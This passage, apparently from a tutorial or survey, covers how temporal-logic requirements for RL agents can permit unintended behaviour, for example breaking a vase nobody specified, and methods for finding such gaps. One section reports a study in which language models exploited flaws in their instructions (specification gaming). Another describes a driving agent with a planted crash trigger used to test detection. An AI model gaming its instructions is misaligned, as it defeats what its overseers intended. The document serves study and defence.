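Voloshin and colleagues favor formulas for a different reason, which is that they separate what is required from what is desirable. In a sum of rewards, enough of something desirable can outweigh a requirement. With a formula, the cost function is used only to choose among policies that already meet the requirement as well as possible. This helps when the formula is right, but in the vase example it is why no cost function can protect the vase.

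Formulas are also explicit. Anyone can list the propositions in G¬h ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ F b and see that none refers to a vase, though people may still misread what the formula allows. Formulas are also easy to amend, because adding G¬v leaves the meaning of the other clauses unchanged, whereas a new penalty changes the balance among all the existing rewards. In a small grid, a model checker can then compute how much the new clause lowers the achievable probability of satisfying the formula. The drop from 1 to 0.9025 shows that protecting the vase conflicts with avoiding the forbidden cells, which the designers might otherwise have discovered only after training.

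### Logic, propositions or optimization

The unintended behavior could come from the logic, the choice of propositions, or the optimization. A simple way to compare these is to change one at a time.

A more expressive logic would not have protected the vase, because no proposition referred to it. Once the proposition v is added, LTL can protect the vase with a two-symbol formula. The logic itself is the problem in narrower cases. LTL can't express how much a vase is worth compared with a fall, or require that another robot still have several options available.

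A gap between the formula and the intended behavior can exist without optimization or learning. The robot that blocked the maze followed a strategy from a synthesis tool. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem in symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

But optimization affects how much harm a gap does. With the vase at (1,3), an agent may or may not break it. With the vase at (4,3), an agent that stops improving at the short route leaves it intact, while one that goes on to gain the last 14 percentage points is certain to break it. Some evidence suggests a similar effect in larger systems. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding.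 All the models exploited flaws in their instructions at non-negligible rates in most settings. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially, while giving the models more room to reason raised it only slightly. Countermeasures applied at the time of use reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

In the vase example, the missing proposition seems to be the more basic fault, because adding it changes which policy is best. Weaker optimization would only make the agent less likely to find the harmful policy, and the agent would also fall into H more often.

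Some researchers try to avoid listing every object by penalizing side effects in general. Klassen and colleagues define negative side effects by how they affect other agents' abilities, and compute plans that minimize them. Leike and colleagues discuss penalizing the agent for differences between the environment and how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. They warn that such a penalty depends on which variables are measured, and that an agent might undo the good it has done to restore the original outcome. A general penalty could protect a vase that nobody thought to ban the agent from breaking, but only if the description of the grid includes the vase.

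## Can people tell from a formula which behaviour it allows?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic because people can read a formula but not the weights of a neural network. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

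A formula can have one exact meaning and still be hard to understand. Someone who approves a formula has to judge every behavior it allows, including behaviors nobody has shown them. Suppose people want the agent in the example grid to visit A and then B without entering H, and a run ends when the agent reaches B after A or breaks one of these rules. Ignore slips, so that a plan is just a path. Here are three formulas with STL time limits:

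| Formula | Is it a good requirement? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| F[2,2] a ∧ F[4,4] b | yes | the only way to be in A after 2 moves and in B after 4 is to go straight east |
| F[0,3] b | no, because no plan satisfies it | B is four moves from the start |
| F[0,8] b ∧ G ¬h | no, because it allows a bad plan | the agent can follow the top row to B and skip A |

A reader can reject a formula such as F[0,8] b ∧ G ¬h after finding one bad plan that it allows, but to approve it they have to be sure that it allows no bad plans.

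### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues put this kind of question to 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic and model checking. Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a grid map for a game of capture the flag and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. After a tutorial and practice questions, participants chose between three answers:

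- The formula is valid, because every plan it allows wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it allows plans that lose.

They saw some formulas in raw STL, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

Participants answered an average of 13.6 of 30 questions correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would average 33%, and answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the 60 cases were valid.

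Participants did call formulas valid more often than not, both when that was correct and when the formula allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one winning plan. In the example grid, a reader who tests F[0,8] b ∧ G ¬h by tracing the short route finds a good plan and may never think of the top row.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested formulas tended to be slightly harder, but this difference was not significant either.

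Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.28, and scores varied a lot among the people who knew the field. Those people were also very confident, and about equally so in their right and wrong answers. The other participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful.

### Making people draw examples

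Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested whether people judge formulas better if they first have to work through examples. For *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), they built ManeuverGame, a grid game in which a person steers an agent and saves its trajectories. The agent wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one cell of any of the red players, which don't move. Each of the 55 participants judged ten pairs of a formula and a map as either valid or invalid.

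A control group just studied the formula and the map. Everyone else had to draw trajectories before answering: three that satisfied the formula and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied the formula and lost to answer "invalid". Some got no feedback on whether their trajectories satisfied the formula. For the rest, a monitor rejected any trajectory that didn't. They could give up on a question after three failed attempts in a row, which counted as a wrong answer.

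| Group | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| formula and map only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| drew trajectories, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| drew trajectories, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, and the differences between them were not significant. But only about 13 to 15 people per group were left in the analysis, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference between 62% and 67% runs from −6 to +16 percentage points.

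Without feedback, 34% of the trajectories violated the formula they were meant to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, while others did not meet whole parts of the formula. With feedback, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 trajectories, or 21%.

Drawing trajectories that a formula allowed was not enough to judge the formula correctly. When the formula was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn allowed trajectories, but when it was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn them. The people who wrongly judged an invalid formula understood it well enough to find winning trajectories it allowed, but they missed the losing ones it also allowed. The reversal also suggests that some people correctly answered "invalid" based on a losing trajectory that the formula forbids.

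Hurley and colleagues think that drawing trajectories may have made people focus too narrowly on some of the possible runs. One participant took a better approach and imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get tagged. If the formula left the robot no way to get tagged, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time.

### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

Accuracy across all of Hurley and colleagues' groups was 65%. This does not show an improvement on the earlier 45%, because guessing alone gives 50% with two possible answers, as in their study, and 33% with three, as in the earlier one. If people knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, they knew about 30% of the answers in Hurley and colleagues' study and about 18% in the earlier one. These estimates are unreliable, since participants in the earlier study clearly did not guess evenly.

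The tasks differed too. Capture the flag includes a return trip, whereas ManeuverGame has one goal and a deadline. ManeuverGame's formulas were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49 for capture the flag. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who seemed to have given up, based on rushing, nonsensical trajectories or giving up on several questions, whereas the 45% from the earlier experiment is an average over everyone who completed it.

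The bias toward "valid" may depend on the setup as well. In ManeuverGame, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid formulas.

### Misreading "eventually" and "until"

People also make mistakes about individual operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying these mistakes after two of them attended a robotics talk where the speaker made an error while introducing LTL and nobody pointed it out, though some of the audience knew LTL. Over two years, the team tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL. Participants judged whether traces satisfied formulas, described formulas in English and wrote formulas from English descriptions.

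The table illustrates four of the common mistakes with robot examples. The motor example comes from *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues.

| Formula | What people take it to mean | What they get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ¬b U a | the agent stays out of B unless it has visited A | an agent that never visits A violates it |
| motor_on U arrived | the motor switches off on arrival | a motor that keeps running after arrival satisfies it |
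| ¬h | the agent never enters H | only the first step counts, so the agent can enter H later |
| F(a ∧ X G ¬a) | the agent is in A at exactly one step | an agent that visits A three times and then stays away satisfies it |

The most common misreading was to overlook that ¬b U a requires a visit to A. About half of one class made this mistake when describing formulas, as did 9 of 11 students in a later group and two of the researchers. Each researcher answered only some of the questions, so their count may be too low.

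The mistake about the motor is easy to make because English uses "until" in both ways. "The motor is on until the robot arrives" suggests that the motor then stops. Someone who reads the formula the same way would approve a requirement that allows the motor to run forever.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", for example by writing just ¬h. In the example grid, ¬h is true of every run because the agent starts outside H.

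The formula F(a ∧ X G ¬a) does not correctly express "visit A exactly once" because F can refer to any visit to A, including the last of several. People seem to expect it to refer to the first. A correct version is ¬a U (a ∧ X G ¬a), which rules out earlier visits. Twelve students in one class, three in another and two formal-methods researchers made this kind of mistake. Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. For the same reason, an agent can visit B before A and still satisfy F(a ∧ F b).

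A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended the tests to LTLf. One of the test formulas was

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)).

The formula requires another red light two steps after each red light, so no finite trace with a red light can satisfy it. Seven responses did not account for this. One of them was that the trace must have at least three states.

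The next table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies. The first two rows come from the 2022 paper, which reports no overall error rate for judging traces.

| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| logic students, 2021 | – | 23% | 47% |
| researchers who knew LTL | – | 15% | 28% |
| students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| students on an LTLf course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
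| researchers at an LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The rows can't be used to rank the groups, because the groups answered different questions and the symposium researchers were short of time. Within each row, though, judging a trace was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. Trained students judged single traces almost perfectly, but a monitor can do that task for them.

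The two lines of research partly agree. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 study's answers about traces and found a similar bias. People had more trouble recognizing when a trace violated a formula than when it satisfied one.

### More encouraging results

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic did well at interpreting and writing LTLf queries that described an agent's behavior, using an interface called ASQ-IT. Some misunderstood the constraints on the agent's trace, most often by ignoring them. Describing behavior one wants to see is also easier than making sure that a formula excludes all unwanted behavior.

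People may also do better if they judge examples instead of formulas. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues asked people to choose between formal rules for who may access which files or devices. Those who only read the rules chose the correct one 40% to 46% of the time. Groups that judged specific access requests succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, although the improvement was not significant for every set of rules.

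For LTL, researchers recruited people with essentially no knowledge of the logic and had them accept or reject example traces. Their choices led to the correct formula in 56% of cases. In the two misconception studies, people trained in LTL wrote a correct formula for the same descriptions in about 44% of cases. This comparison favors the novices, because the correct formula was always among the candidates their choices narrowed down, while the trained people had to write it themselves.

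### Language models as readers

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested whether language models can judge if a trace satisfies a requirement. They generated traces of random events, such as a red oval seen next to a deer, and asked whether event A occurred, followed by event B at a later step. This requirement is written F(A ∧ X F B), the "sequenced visit" pattern. Half of the traces satisfied it, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

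Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell to nearly chance as the distance grew. The strongest models stayed accurate on this formula at distances of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell with distance on a more complex formula. It also fell when they had to check up to 20 requirements at once, or when each step described more objects.

In a separate test, the models looked for violations in records of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or did science experiments. Giving the models a correct list of the propositions true at each step did not reliably help, so they apparently had trouble with the order and timing of events, not just with recognizing them. When a model only labeled which propositions were true at each step and a program applied formula progression to the labels, even small models did better than the largest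 ones working alone.

One of the models tested on these records was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which several generations of models have since overtaken, so current models may well do better. There is little reason to use a language model where a monitor gives an exact verdict. A language model would be more useful if it could detect whether a formula allows behaviour people don't want, but Alamdari and colleagues did not test this.

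### Would real reviewers do better?

Each validation experiment took place in a single session, and most participants were new to formal methods. Hurley and colleagues found no significant benefit from expertise, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. Practice might help, as Siu and colleagues cite research on Z, an older specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that adapts its exercises to each learner's strengths and weaknesses.

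Real reviewers also have knowledge of their field that participants in an abstract game lack. They may have more at stake too, since the participants earned money for each correct answer but lost nothing extra for approving a formula that allowed a disaster.

Other differences make real reviews harder. In both games, the intent was to win, and the rules defined winning exactly, so a computer could have answered every question by searching for an allowed plan that loses. Hurley and colleagues chose this intent so that each question would have an objectively correct answer, and they expect less clear-cut intents to be harder to check.

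The maps also showed everything that mattered for winning, but a reviewer of G¬h ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ F b would have to think of the vase without seeing it in the formula. Neither experiment tested whether people notice that a relevant fact is missing, so the accuracy rates may overstate how often they would catch such gaps.

### What a sign-off is worth

Suppose 20 out of 100 formulas are flawed, and a reviewer correctly judges 65% of the sound formulas and 65% of the flawed ones. The reviewer approves 52 of the 80 sound formulas and 7 of the 20 flawed ones. About 12% of the approved formulas are flawed, compared with 20% before the review. The reviewer also rejects 28 sound formulas.

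If a second, independent reviewer also had to approve each formula, the share of flawed formulas among those approved would fall to about 7%, but the two reviewers would approve only 34 of the 80 sound ones. In practice, reviewers are not independent, because many people misread the same operators in the same way. A reviewer who tends to answer "valid", like the participants in the capture-the-flag study, would also let more flawed formulas through.

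An approval based only on reading the formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula matches the intent, even from a confident expert. A rejection can be much stronger evidence of a mismatch if it comes with an example trajectory, because a monitor can confirm that the formula allows the trajectory, and the people who wrote the requirement can say whether they want it.

This suggests asking reviewers to find the worst behavior the formula allows, rather than whether it looks right, and using a monitor to check each attempt. If they find nothing, the sign-off should record what they tried, because "we looked for a run that skips A and found none" is more informative than "approved". Software can help by choosing edge cases for them to judge.

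## How can permitted but unintended behaviour be found?

A computer can detect some flaws in a requirement before anyone looks at the grid or the agent. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a program that checks a formula for three things in turn:

- **Validity.** Some trace should satisfy the formula, and some trace should violate it. If no trace satisfies it, every agent fails. If no trace violates it, every agent passes.
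- **Redundancy.** No clause should already follow from the other clauses.
- **Vacuity.** Every part of the formula should make a difference to what it requires.

One of their examples concerns a car that should, at some point in its first 30 seconds, exceed a speed of 100 and stay above it for 20 seconds. A user with a background in formal logic wrote F[0,30](p → G[0,20] p), where p means that the speed is above 100. Every possible drive satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in those 30 seconds, p is false at that moment, so the implication is true and the formula is satisfied. If the speed stays above 100 throughout, G[0,20] p is true at the start, which also satisfies the formula. The user needed ∧ instead of →.

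In the example grid, someone might write F(a → F b) to mean "go to A and then to B". This formula holds if the agent is ever outside A. The agent starts outside A, so every run satisfies it, even one that goes straight into H. The validity check misses this mistake because it considers every imaginable trace, including one where the agent is in A at every step and never in B. That trace violates the formula but can't occur in the grid.

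A redundant clause is harmless in itself, but it can reveal a misunderstanding. The most common misreading of "until" is to overlook that ¬b U a requires a visit to A. Someone who misreads it this way might add F a to the running example, and the program would correct them by reporting that F a already follows from ¬b U a.

### Passing for the wrong reason

The formula G(a → F b) requires the agent to go to B after every visit to A. An agent that never visits A satisfies it vacuously. Under the standard definition, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits to Beer and colleagues, a pass is vacuous if one can replace some part of the formula with any other formula without changing the verdict.

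Nobody can try every replacement, so the usual test tries only the most demanding one. Rewriting the arrow as "or" gives G(¬a ∨ F b). The test then replaces one proposition, along with any negation sign, with "false" and checks the result. Replacing b leaves G ¬a. If the agent also satisfies this formula, its pass did not depend on B.

Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that would still hold if strengthened. They note that such properties often point to a problem in the model, its environment or the property itself. Here the cause might be a wall around A, a missing label or an agent that avoids A.

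The test also works on a formula without an agent. Replacing b with "false" in F(a → F b) gives F ¬a. If A and B don't overlap, any step in B is outside A, so the original formula already implies F ¬a and the mention of B adds nothing.

This test can raise false alarms on single runs. The long route visits A and then B, which is the behaviour G(a → F b) is meant to capture. But the route ends in B, so on a finite trace it also satisfies G F b, the formula left after replacing ¬a with "false". Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore have a narrower test for single runs, which checks only whether the condition before the arrow ever came true.

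A run that never visits A satisfies G(a → F b) without testing whether the agent goes on to B. Suppose 100 runs satisfy the formula, but the agent visited A in only 10 of them. Among runs that visit A, the failure rate could then be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If the agent had visited A in all 100 runs, that upper bound would be 3%.

Dokhanchi and colleagues applied their three checks to 87 formulas from a study in which people used a graphical tool to specify requirements for a car. Twenty participants had little or no experience with requirements, and ten worked in industry. Five formulas failed the validity check, nine had a redundant clause and five were vacuous. The other 68 passed but could still be wrong, because no check of this kind can detect that someone typed a speed limit of 60 instead of 160.

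The checks can also be slow for formulas with time limits. The paper lists times for five flawed formulas. Four took between 7 and 126 seconds to check, and one took 11 hours.

### Asking a planner for a bad run

A planner can search the grid for a run that satisfies the formula and also does something bad. In the running example, with v true in the cell (4,3) where the vase stands, the query is

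G¬h ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ F b ∧ F v.

The planner combines the grid with a monitor for this formula and looks for a path to a satisfying state. The shortest one takes six moves. The agent goes east twice to A, north, east into the vase, east again and south to B. Its trace is

∅ ∅ {a} ∅ {v} ∅ {b}.

This run shows a flaw in the formula. The search involved no agent, and more training would not help because the run already satisfies the requirement. A model checker can determine whether a particular agent behaves this way by computing the probability of the same combined formula under the agent's policy. This probability is 1 for a policy that takes the long route and 0 for one that takes the short route.

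The planner can also prove that the requirement excludes a behaviour, by finding no run that satisfies the query. For example, no run can satisfy the query if F v is replaced with F h, so the requirement excludes entering H. In a small grid the search covers every possibility, so this proof holds for all policies, as long as the map and labels are correct.

This method requires someone to suspect the bad behavior first. A person who hasn't thought of the vase won't define v, and the query can't be written without v. A reviewer can rely less on guesswork by asking for a satisfying run through each cell in turn. In the example grid, that takes 12 queries, one for each cell outside H, and all 12 succeed. If the reviewer sees the runs on a picture of the room, one of them visibly goes through the vase. These queries cover only single cells, and covering every ordered pair of different cells would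 take 132.

In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) wrote STL formulas for dangerous situations on highways. They found an unsuspected flaw in a draft formula by using their tool, STL Debugger, to generate behavior that satisfied it. In one example, the two vehicles were too far apart to affect each other, which showed that the formula's definition of danger was too loose. They replaced that definition with one based on a safe following distance.

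They also used the tool to compare drafts by asking for behavior that satisfies the old formula but not the new one. If the new formula is the running example plus G¬v, this query is the same as the one for the vase. The reverse query checks whether a rewritten formula allows anything that the old one excluded.

### Changing a good run

Another approach is to take a run that people want, make it worse and check whether the formula rejects it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes this kind of test for program specifications. One specification was meant to describe the shared elements of two lists. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists but did not require the result to include everything they shared, so an empty list always passed. Expert reviewers had labeled this specification "strong", but an automated test found the gap.

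The short route without slips is a good run in the example grid. Here are four ways to spoil it:

| Change | Does the formula reject it? |
|---|---|
| stop at A | yes |
| follow the top row to B and skip A | yes |
| enter H after A, then continue to B | yes |
| leave A to the north and go through the vase | no |

The result depends on the choice of changes. The formula would have a perfect score with only the first three. Lahiri points out that the changes should resemble mistakes that people or AI systems actually make.

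One can also change the environment. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* mentions coverage metrics, which are computed by changing the system and checking whether the specification still holds. If it does, the specification doesn't cover the changed element. For example, removing the vase from the grid changes no verdict. A program could test every object in a simulator this way, so nobody would need to suspect the vase beforehand. However, it would also list every object that nobody cares about.

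### Learning the formula from judgments

People can also judge example runs and leave the formula to a program. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, present an algorithm for LTLf that works as follows:

1. A person labels ten example traces as acceptable or not.
2. The program generates every formula up to a certain size, apart from obvious duplicates, and keeps those that agree with all the labels. The smallest becomes the current hypothesis.
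3. It picks a rival from the remaining formulas and searches for a trace on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, the person labels that trace. The program discards every formula that gives the wrong verdict on it. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no remaining formula disagrees with the hypothesis. It then considers larger formulas, up to a set limit.

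In the example grid, the hypothesis might be F(a ∧ F b) and the rival (¬b U a) ∧ F b. The hypothesis accepts a run that reaches B by the top row, goes west to A and returns to B, but the rival rejects it. The person can judge this run without reading any formulas. If they reject it, the program discards F(a ∧ F b), along with F a ∧ F b and every other formula that accepts the run.

The algorithm identified all 36 target formulas in every run. For 20 of them, it could query any sequence of labels, and it needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond the first ten. The other 16 concerned specific environments, including an office, a taxi grid and rooms with a locked door. For these, it queried only runs that could occur in the environment, and it needed an average of 2.5 labels beyond the first ten. Some searches involved over five million formulas.

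Choosing the traces carefully matters. One version of the program compared the hypothesis with only three rivals per round and stopped if none of them led to a question. When it tried the smallest rivals first, it succeeded in only 40 of 80 runs in the environments. Across several ways of ordering the rivals, 135 runs in the environments ended with a wrong formula, and up to 300 random test runs per formula exposed only 21 of these formulas. Most of the wrong formulas differed from the target only on very rare runs.

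These results come from a simulated teacher, a program that knew the target formula and labelled every trace correctly. A person who mislabels 3% of traces has a 39% chance of getting at least one of 16 labels wrong, and one wrong label permanently eliminates the correct formula. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and noisy labels to future work.

Some evidence from programming suggests that a similar method helps people. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which outputs are right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. But judging the output of a short function may be easier than judging an agent's long run.

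The teacher in Roy and Huang's experiments could also give hints, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Wrong hints did little harm if the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. When it used them to exclude formulas, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

Formula size is another limit. The largest targets had seven symbols, counting ¬h as one, and the running example has nine. One trial with a limit of nine symbols generated 31 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory, though it took only 70 seconds.

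### Differences that the learner can't see

A learned formula may be right only on one map. In the taxi grid, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" agree on every possible run, because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. Similarly, if walls in the example grid forced every path to B through A, the learner could return F b. An agent that followed this formula on a map without the walls could skip A.

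Facts outside the chosen propositions are a more serious problem. Consider two runs that both have the trace

∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ {a} ∅ {b}.

In one run, the agent goes along the top row as far as the vase, turns back to A and continues east to B. In the other, it steps back and forth near the start before taking the top row to A and then going east. Every formula over a, b and h is either true of both runs or false of both, so the learner gains nothing by asking about both. If the learner shows the person only the labels, the person can't see the vase either.

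Showing the full runs would help only partly. If a person accepted one of these runs and rejected the other, no formula would fit the labels, which would reveal that a proposition was missing. But if the person rejected only the long route, the program might find a formula that accounts for the rejection by something it can express, such as the number of steps between A and B.

### Describing what a policy does

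A program can also infer formulas from the behavior of trained policies. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) starts with policies already sorted into good and bad. Its tool, PriTL, goes through LTL formulas from small to large and computes the exact probability that each one holds in the Markov chain induced by each policy. It stops when it finds a formula that is clearly more probable under all the good policies than under any bad one. If no single formula separates the two groups, it tries combinations of formulas.

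They tested it on an 8 × 8 version of *Frozen Lake* with two camps, a and b. Ten good policies had learned to reach camp a without ever falling into a hole. Ten bad ones had learned only to reach the camp. In under two seconds, the tool returned

P>0.76(G ¬h),

which is the requirement missing from the bad policies' training.

The tool finds a difference between the good and bad policies, which may be only part of the requirement. When the task was F(a ∧ F b) (reach a, then b) and the bad policies were half-trained, it returned a formula about reaching b. With more examples, it returned one about reaching both a and b. Neither formula included the order, presumably because the bad policies differed from the good ones more in whether they reached the camps than in the order they reached them.

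Missing propositions can also make the answer misleading. Suppose people label the short route good because it spares the vase, and the long route bad. With only the propositions a, b and h, one of the smallest formulas that separates them is P>0.07(F h). The good policy does have more than a 7% chance of entering H, but that isn't why people preferred it. If v is available, the tool finds G¬v instead, because its probability is 1 for the short route and 0 for the long one.

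The same calculation could show which cells a single policy visits. If each cell had its own proposition, a model checker would report that the long route passes through each of the five cells in the top row with probability 1. The requirement does not force any of these visits, so a reviewer could check just those five cells for anything the agent should not touch.

If there is no model of the environment, people can search recordings of the agent. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) gave 13 graduate students a driving agent with a planted fault. The agent began trying to crash when it was in a certain position relative to another car in the second lane. Eight students could request clips by describing how the clips should start and end, and five watched a fixed selection. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. The students who could request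 clips also revised their first guesses more often, but the groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

Such a search finds only behaviour that the user thinks to ask about and that appears in the recordings. If it returns no clips of a behaviour, the agent may still do it in situations that nobody recorded.

### Close calls and independent measures

A reviewer's time is limited, so it makes sense to show them the runs most likely to cause disagreement. For formulas with measured quantities, these are often the passing runs with the lowest STL scores. A reviewer who sees the agent walk along the edge of H may decide that the required distance is too small.

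For a yes-or-no formula, the program can make small changes to the formula and show the reviewer runs that only one of the two versions accepts. For (¬b U a) ∧ F b, these might include a run that visits B, then A, then B again, which the formula rejects, and a run that visits A twice before B, which it accepts. If the reviewer disagrees with either result, the formula needs to change.

Close calls help to find a limit that is slightly wrong, but they are less useful for finding a missing fact. When the agent breaks the vase, it is two moves from H and well within every limit the formula sets, so a display of close calls may not include that moment.

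Measures independent of the agent's training can help find such behaviour. Leike and colleagues' hidden scores revealed failures because they measured something the agents had not trained on. In the example grid, a tester could count the objects whose condition has changed by the end of the run. If no move slips, the count is 0 for the short route and 1 for the long one. The count includes the broken vase even if nobody thought of vases, provided that the simulator tracks the vase's condition.

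The measure would also count an item that the agent was supposed to pick up, so a person still has to interpret the result. Using many measures increases the number of false alarms. With 20 independent measures and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 64%. If developers start training the agent on a measure, a good score on it is no longer independent evidence.

### Choosing a method

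| Method | Needs | Can find | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks on the formula | the formula | contradictions, formulas that every trace satisfies, parts with no effect | mistakes that make logical sense |
| vacuity check on an agent | its runs or induced chain | passes in which the condition never arose | bad behavior after the condition arises |
| planner query | a model of the grid and a suspicion | a bad run that the formula allows, or proof that there is none | behavior that nobody suspected |
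| changed runs | good runs and ways to spoil them | changes that the formula fails to reject | changes that nobody tried |
| distinguishing queries | propositions, a size limit and reliable judgments | the formula that fits the judgments | facts outside the propositions, larger formulas |
| inference from policies | induced chains of good and bad policies | a difference in behavior | differences outside the propositions |
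| clip search | recordings and a question | examples of the behavior in question | behavior that nobody asked about or recorded |
| close calls | a score or variants of the formula, and a reviewer | limits in the wrong place | harm far from any limit |
| independent measures | extra data from each run | side effects that the formula ignores | effects that nobody measured |

The checks on the formula are a sensible first step because they need so little. But finding something like the vase when nobody suspects it requires more information than the formula's propositions contain. A method can show people the whole scene or record what happens to objects that no proposition mentions.

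### When the repairs conflict

People tend to add a clause to the requirement for each gap they find, and together the clauses can make the task impossible. With G¬v added to the running example, every permitted route to B goes through (4,2). If a reviewer then bans that cell too because it seems too dangerous, column 4 is closed and no run can reach B, so the best achievable probability of satisfying the requirement is 0.

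The validity check doesn't detect this, because the trace ∅ {a} {b} still satisfies all the clauses. Only a search of the grid shows that no path produces such a trace. The search is therefore worth repeating after every new clause, along with the calculation of the best achievable probability.

The same calculation can help people choose which clause to give up. Lifting the ban on (4,2) brings the best probability back to 0.9025. Lifting the ban on the vase's cell instead brings it to 0.95, since the agent then makes only one move that could slip into a forbidden cell. Without these figures, the developers would see only that the agent always fails, and might spend a long time trying to fix its training.
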